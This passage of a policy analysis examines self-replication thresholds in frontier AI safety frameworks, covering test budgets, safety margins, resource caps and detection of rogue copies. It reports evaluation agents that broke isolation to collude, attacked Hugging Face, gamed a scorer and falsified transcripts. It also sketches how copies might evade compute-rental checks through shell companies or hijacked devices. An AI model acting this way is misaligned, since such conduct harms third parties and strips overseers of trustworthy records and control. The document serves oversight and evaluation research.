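However, people may notice a harmful population only after it has become hard to remove. The harm done by a few weak copies is a poor guide to what their descendants might do with more money, better scaffolds or a newer open-weight model. A threshold set at clear harm would give no warning. The 2024 checkpoint was a sensible compromise because it required preparation and further tests without automatically triggering the full safeguards. But it only measured software tasks lasting up to a working day. The best models can now complete much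 longer tasks, so it would no longer distinguish between leading models. Anthropic removed the checkpoint without adding a later one for the stage it had described in 2023, in which a model can gather resources and avoid shutdown in the real world.

### Which level of replication to choose

If the threshold is meant to protect other upper bounds, the ability to copy weights is the wrong place for it, because copying alone does not enlarge a model's budget. Current models can already copy weights.

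The right level for a replication threshold depends on the budgets that the other bounds allow for. Anthropic defines its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons by what a well-resourced team could do with the model, and gives a programme with millions of dollars as an example. Copies that could together obtain $50,000 would have less money than such a team, so their money would not weaken that bound. That sum might matter a great deal to a bound that assumed a lone amateur with $1,000. A developer can respond by setting a low replication threshold, or by testing for amateur misuse with a much larger budget. If the developer can show that a model stays below the danger threshold with $10 million, it does not need to worry about copies that could obtain only $50,000.

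To set a threshold at a larger population, a developer would need to know how much money the copies could eventually obtain, which nobody can measure directly. The growth condition is a more practical threshold. In the earlier example, where 1% of the copies were removed each day, a copy had to earn more than $49.20 a day for the population to grow. The copies' combined budget would stay close to what they started with if they earned less than that, but if they earned more, the population's eventual size would depend on customers, processors and police, which an evaluator cannot learn about by testing the model.

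Self-supporting growth is a less arbitrary threshold than a score on a list of tasks. However, a model could cross that threshold without changing if the price of renting compute fell, and a developer that had published the weights while the price was high could do nothing about it.

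## How should testing change before and after that threshold?

A replication threshold is useful only if the developer notices a model approaching it. A single test before release can miss this, because a model's ability may rise a lot during training, and people keep finding better scaffolds after training ends. Once a model has passed the threshold, further tests of ability can't provide an upper bound by themselves. An upper bound then also requires limiting something else, such as the resources that copies could obtain.

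### Testing during training and afterwards

Kinniment and colleagues had noted the need for tests during training, and Anthropic's 2023 policy scheduled one after every fourfold increase in effective compute. The company would have run three tests during a 100-fold increase, at 4, 16 and 64 times the starting amount.

Anthropic also aimed for a sixfold safety margin, so tests should trigger a warning when a model has one-sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous one. If a model falls just short of triggering the warning, its effective compute can grow fourfold before the next test and still be a third below the dangerous level, so training can continue while the testers work. With a threefold margin, the model could become dangerous before the next test.

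The policy also required tests every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning, scaffolds and tools. In earlier tests by Kinniment and colleagues, the released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than an early version, possibly because of fine-tuning, although OpenAI had fine-tuned it to be helpful and harmless, not to replicate. The released version could also work with longer texts, which may explain part of the difference.

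Anthropic has since loosened these rules. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) takes a similarly flexible approach.

| Policy | When the developer tests or reports | Safety margin | Effort put into the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | Tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Sixfold in effective compute | Improvements costing up to 1% of training, and about $1,000 per attempt at a replication task |
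| Anthropic, version 2.0 (2024) | Tests after every fourfold rise, or after six months of improvements to a trained model | Informal estimates of what further scaling and research would add | Enough to match what adversaries would probably do |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Risk reports every three to six months, with extra analysis after a significant jump in ability or risk | Left to the company's judgement | Left to the company's judgement |
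| Google, version 3.1 (2026) | Tests before a new model's first external release, and again after a gain in ability that could undermine the case for its safety | Alert thresholds meant to give warning before the next assessment | Scaffolds, computing power and other additions that users are likely to supply |

According to Anthropic, its teams had to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones to keep to the three-month schedule. The company dropped the sixfold margin because the science of evaluation was too immature to show how large the margin should be. Fewer, better tests may well be an improvement. But doubt about the right margin is also a reason to choose a large one, and outsiders can check a stated number more easily than an informal estimate.

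*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that developers set margins either in effective compute or in months. A margin set in compute lasts fewer months when progress speeds up. At the ninefold yearly increase in Anthropic's illustration, new models would exceed a sixfold margin in about ten months. At an 81-fold yearly increase, they would exceed it in about five, so a report due every six months could come too late. Anthropic's extra analyses would help if the company recognised the jump in ability quickly.

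*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises an earlier version of Google's policy for giving no justification that its evaluations were comprehensive enough. That version mentioned scaffolds. The 2026 version also mentions the computing power a model uses while it works, but still requires only an "appropriate" amount of it, which gives outsiders little to check.

### Budgets for a population instead of a user

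The EU's code of practice requires developers that sign it to test models with at least state-of-the-art elicitation, matched to the abilities of likely misusers and to the model's expected use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Developers can do this by adjusting computing power, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompts.

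This rule is sensible for human attackers, but a developer that matched its tests to a well-funded criminal gang could still learn little about what thousands of cooperating copies could do. The institute cites tests on chemical and biological weapons that measure success within five attempts, while a population of copies could make thousands.

A developer can make up for a small test budget with a larger safety margin. In the earlier invented example, each tenfold rise in spending added 5 points of dangerous ability. A test with $1,000 needs a margin of more than 15 points to cover a population with $1 million, while a test with $100,000 needs more than 5. The cheaper test's larger margin will raise more false alarms and depends more on the assumed gain per tenfold rise in spending.

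Large tests cost less if the developer limits them to the few tasks that matter most. Ten tasks at $100,000 each would cost $1 million. Anthropic's first policy allowed testing in stages, with more demanding tests run only if earlier ones gave warning signs. However, a model with a 0.1% chance of success will usually fail all of its first 20 attempts. If only a complete success counts as a warning sign, the developer will probably never run the expensive test that could have revealed the danger. The developer therefore has to record partial progress in the earlier tests.

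Besides giving agents a larger budget, testers should let them inherit notes from earlier agents, share tools and divide up the work, because a population can do more than a single agent with extra tokens. Some of these methods have already produced large gains. Outside testers may not know the best methods, though. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, notes that ways of drawing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share.

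### Component skills and the whole chain

Replication requires many steps, which testers can examine separately or ask an agent to complete from start to finish. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that ethics or cost may rule out a complete test. For instance, testing whether copies can support themselves for a year would take a year and might involve real customers or victims.

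Component tests also give earlier warning than tests of the whole chain. Suppose a chain has five independent steps. Model A succeeds at four of them 90% of the time, but at the fifth only 1% of the time. Model B succeeds at each step 30% of the time. Model A completes the whole chain in 0.66% of attempts and model B in 0.24%, so in 20 attempts both would probably score zero. If someone then wrote a tool that raised model A's success rate on the fifth step to 90%, it would complete the chain 59% of the time. Raising model B's success rate on one step to 90% would increase its completion rate to only 0.73%.

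Some of the failures in 2023 looked more like model A's. Kinniment and colleagues asked each agent to make its own scaffold restart after a crash. Two agents never switched on the scheduling program meant to do this. Another agent, which was setting up a language model on a rented server, failed to save the key it needed to log in. A better prompt might have prevented these mistakes, but a score for the complete task would not distinguish them from a basic lack of skill.

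Kinniment and colleagues supplied accounts, without which many runs would have ended at the registration page before testing the later steps. They also wanted a variety of indicators, so that one new skill would not change all the results at once.

AISI warned that a model that passes every component test may still fail at the whole chain if it loses track of its plan or makes a mistake that only causes trouble later. Failing one component test does not prove that a model cannot complete the chain if a person could supply the missing part. For example, someone who has stolen the model's weights could open its first bank account. Component tests are therefore better for deciding when to prepare, and whole-chain tests are better for finding out whether the skills work together.

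Testers can combine the two by letting an agent attempt the whole chain. When it fails a step, they record the failure, repair the step and let the agent continue. The final result no longer shows what the agent can do alone, but it shows how many repairs the agent needed to succeed. If one small repair is enough, the safety margin is thin even though the unaided agent scored zero.

### Keeping to the stated budget

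An upper bound from a test applies to the budget the agents actually had. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated with each other, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By working together, the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked.

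If the stated budget is one isolated agent, a success with help from hundreds of others doesn't show what one agent can do. A failure despite that help would be stronger evidence of inability, since C(m, b) never falls as b grows, but only if the agents used the help on the task. Many of these agents worked on deceiving the scorer instead, so a low score would have been weak evidence of inability.

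Testers therefore need records that the agents cannot alter, covering computing power, communication and outside access. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Its investigators also lacked some of the relevant records and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read the rest. Working out how large each agent's budget had been would be hard after such an incident, so testers have to enforce the limits during the test.

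A test can also use less than its stated budget. For example, an agent given $1,000 might get stuck in a loop after spending $50. Anthropic therefore planned to have a person read the transcripts of failed attempts, so that testers could change the scaffold if the model kept giving up early.

### Safety cases without inability

Once a model can replicate and support itself, its developer needs a safety case that does not depend mainly on the model's inability to cause harm. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case for a coding agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5. The case offers three lines of argument that the probability of harm is below 1 in 40,000. One is that the agent lacks the scheming ability needed to sabotage a company's code deliberately. According to the paper, any future version of the case will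 probably omit this argument.

Without the inability argument, the other two would have to be much more reliable. If harm occurs only when all three arguments fail, and they fail independently, each could have a 1 in 34 chance of failing. To keep the overall risk about the same with two arguments, each could have no more than a 1 in 200 chance of failing. The paper concedes that its overall figure needs more justification. It also records an objection to the inability argument, which is that a misaligned AI could cause harm without understanding its own situation.

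Anthropic expects a similar change in arguments about sabotage by AI systems. At first, a developer might rely heavily on the limits of a model's ability. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer would also cite restricted access, monitoring and evidence that the model doesn't tend to deceive or sabotage its users.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies an established assurance method to the cyber inability template by Goemans and colleagues, and notes that some doubt typically remains even when much of a case is well supported. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins (2026) proposes rethinking safety cases for AI alignment with methods from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. Those methods could make the arguments more rigorous, but unlike a reactor, an AI agent may look for ways around its safety limits, as the agents in the July incident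 did.

### Limiting the resources that copies can reach

Suppose that security measures keep a model's budget at or below b_cap. This cap then takes the place of b_max, the largest budget the model will meet, and the upper bound holds if

C(m, b_cap) < T.

In the earlier example, the model scored 70 with $100,000, and the threshold was 75. With a cap of $100,000, the evaluator doesn't need to know whether the model would score 85 or 200 with $100 million. The cap restores the upper bound without a better measurement of C, but the evaluator still needs good evidence about C up to the cap.

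Because a capable model might get around the cap, the evaluator needs a second bound, on the model's ability to defeat the cap with the $100,000 it already has. This doesn't make the reasoning circular, because a model that can't defeat the cap with $100,000 will never have $1 million to try again.

The July incident shows how this reasoning can fail. A limit that stops one isolated agent might not stop hundreds working together, so b_cap has to include everything the agents behind the limit could pool. A spending cap also still allows cheap changes to the model. Some of the fine-tuning runs described earlier cost tens of dollars, so the evaluator needs a bound on the modified models that copies could produce under the cap.

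The most direct cap on a closed model is to keep its weights on the developer's servers, where the developer controls how much computing power it gets and can switch it off. For its most demanding risk levels, Anthropic recommends protection roughly equal to the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, but says it cannot commit to this unilaterally. In May 2025 it also excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand, reasoning that theft by the few employees capable of it would add little to the risks it was considering. If a model could support itself after being stolen, theft by one such employee could be enough to remove the cap.

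Checks on who rents computing power could provide a second cap if the weights got out. Suppose every provider verified the identity of customers who spent more than $10,000 a month, and the providers compared their records. To rent $1 million of computing in a month without being checked, a population of AI copies would need 100 accounts that nobody had linked. Each account would give investigators another chance to notice something wrong.

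These checks would need cooperation between providers in many countries, since copies could move to whichever provider had the weakest checks. Shell companies might pass the checks, as the METR researchers who studied rogue replication expected. Copies could also avoid renting by using hijacked devices or gaming cards. Rental checks may keep the population smaller, but they give an evaluator a firm number for b_cap only if someone can also estimate the computing power available outside the rental market.

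### Limiting the time before discovery

A population of copies that starts small needs time to reach a dangerous size, so early discovery can also limit its budget. Suppose each copy costs $48 a day to run and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being noticed each day. Spending $1 million on computing takes about 20,800 copy-days (one copy-day is one copy running for one day). If the chances are independent, the probability that nobody notices any copy before the $1 million is spent is about 12%.

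Faster growth shortens the time the population needs but doesn't change this probability, because the copies still have to run for the same total number of days. To reduce the probability to 1%, defenders would need to raise the daily chance of noticing each copy to about 1 in 4,500. Cloud providers could estimate their detection rate by running harmless programs that imitate a population of copies and measuring how long their staff take to find them.

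Discovery must also lead to removal. A population that grows by 10% a day would become about seven times as large during a three-week investigation. If defenders then removed 99% of the copies, the survivors could grow back to the number before the removal in about seven weeks. The estimate also fails if the copies all hide where nobody is watching, because their chances of being discovered are then not independent.

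A simulation by the research group EleutherAI models a related contest within AI development, between AI work that supports human oversight and AI work that undermines it. Under its central assumptions, the share that undermines oversight settles at about 25%. Detection and repair would have to be three to six times as effective to bring that share just below 10%, which the group treats as the start of high risk. The percentages are speculative because the simulation assumes that all misbehaviour tends to reproduce itself in later systems, which the group says is not true today. But they show how strongly the outcome can depend on the speed of detection and repair.

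### Evidence about what a model tends to do

A model that can replicate may never try to unless someone tells it to. Testers can look for evidence of whether it would try unprompted by giving it opportunities to copy itself or exceed its instructions. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre proposes combining triggers based on ability with benchmarks of safe behaviour, though it acknowledges that these benchmarks are still in development. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also calls for tests of what systems tend to do and describes the science as being at an early stage.

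A very low rate of misbehaviour may still be too high for a widely used model. If a model tried to replicate in one out of every million tasks, and customers gave it ten million tasks a day, it would make about ten attempts a day. By the rule described earlier, ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about three million clean test runs. The test tasks would also have to resemble real use closely enough that the model behaved the same way in testing as in use.

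New tests may also reveal problems that older ones missed. EleutherAI found some evidence in Anthropic's published reports that newer audits detect more misbehaviour in the same models. In the July incident, agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway, so a model's understanding of the rules is weak evidence that it will follow them.

Evidence of good behaviour has little value after a model's weights are stolen, because the thief can fine-tune the model or tell it to replicate. It is most useful while the developer controls the weights and can stop people from changing them. It then helps the developer judge whether the model might misuse the access it was given inside the company, a danger that weight security doesn't cover.

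### Protecting likely targets

Defenders can also raise T, the level of ability an attacker needs, without changing C(m, b). If better protection raised the threshold from 75 to 80 in the earlier example, a population would need $10 million instead of $1 million to reach it. Measures against fraud would also help, by reducing the copies' income and therefore their growth.

The people responsible for these defences need to know which attacks to expect. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes, recommend ways to detect and respond to them early, and share both with policymakers. But each kind of harm needs its own defences, since a measure such as stronger passwords doesn't protect people from a biological weapon.

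Protection also works better for some targets than for others. A population looking for money can move from a well-protected company to a poorly protected one, so defending the largest companies may only change which companies are robbed. An attack on a power grid requires a particular target, so protecting that target raises the threshold directly.

### Options for open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer enforce its own cap on the model's budget. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says that the EU code requires security protections for a model until the developer publicly releases or retires it. Evidence of good behaviour also loses most of its value once the weights are public, as it does after they are stolen.

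The developer's last chance to establish a bound is therefore before publication. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that testers make foreseeable improvements to a model, including fine-tuning to remove safety filters or add specialised knowledge, and describes this as especially important for models whose weights a developer intends to publish.

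The safety margin also has to last longer for an open model than for a closed one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better scaffolds and fine-tuning add 4 points a year to what people can get from a model. A developer that retests a closed model every six months, and can withdraw it, needs a margin of 2 points for these improvements. If people use an open model for five years, the margin has to be 20 points, and nobody can shorten that period once the model is published.

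Google's policy allows the company to release the weights of a model above one of its danger thresholds if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. It may also consider what similar public models can already do. That comparison is reasonable when the new model is no better than those already available, but it is a weaker argument for releasing what would become the most capable open model, because existing populations of copies could switch to it.

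After a model is published, the remaining options are checks on computing rental, early discovery of copies and protection of targets. These measures depend mainly on cloud providers, police and potential victims, who had no part in the decision to publish. The measures work regardless of which model the copies run, so governments could prepare them before any open model passes the threshold.

A developer could make its forecast more reliable by offering the model as a paid service for some months before publishing the weights. It would see which scaffolds and tools outsiders built, and could repeat its tests with the best of them while it could still withdraw the model. It would learn less about fine-tuning, which people can do much more freely once they have the weights.
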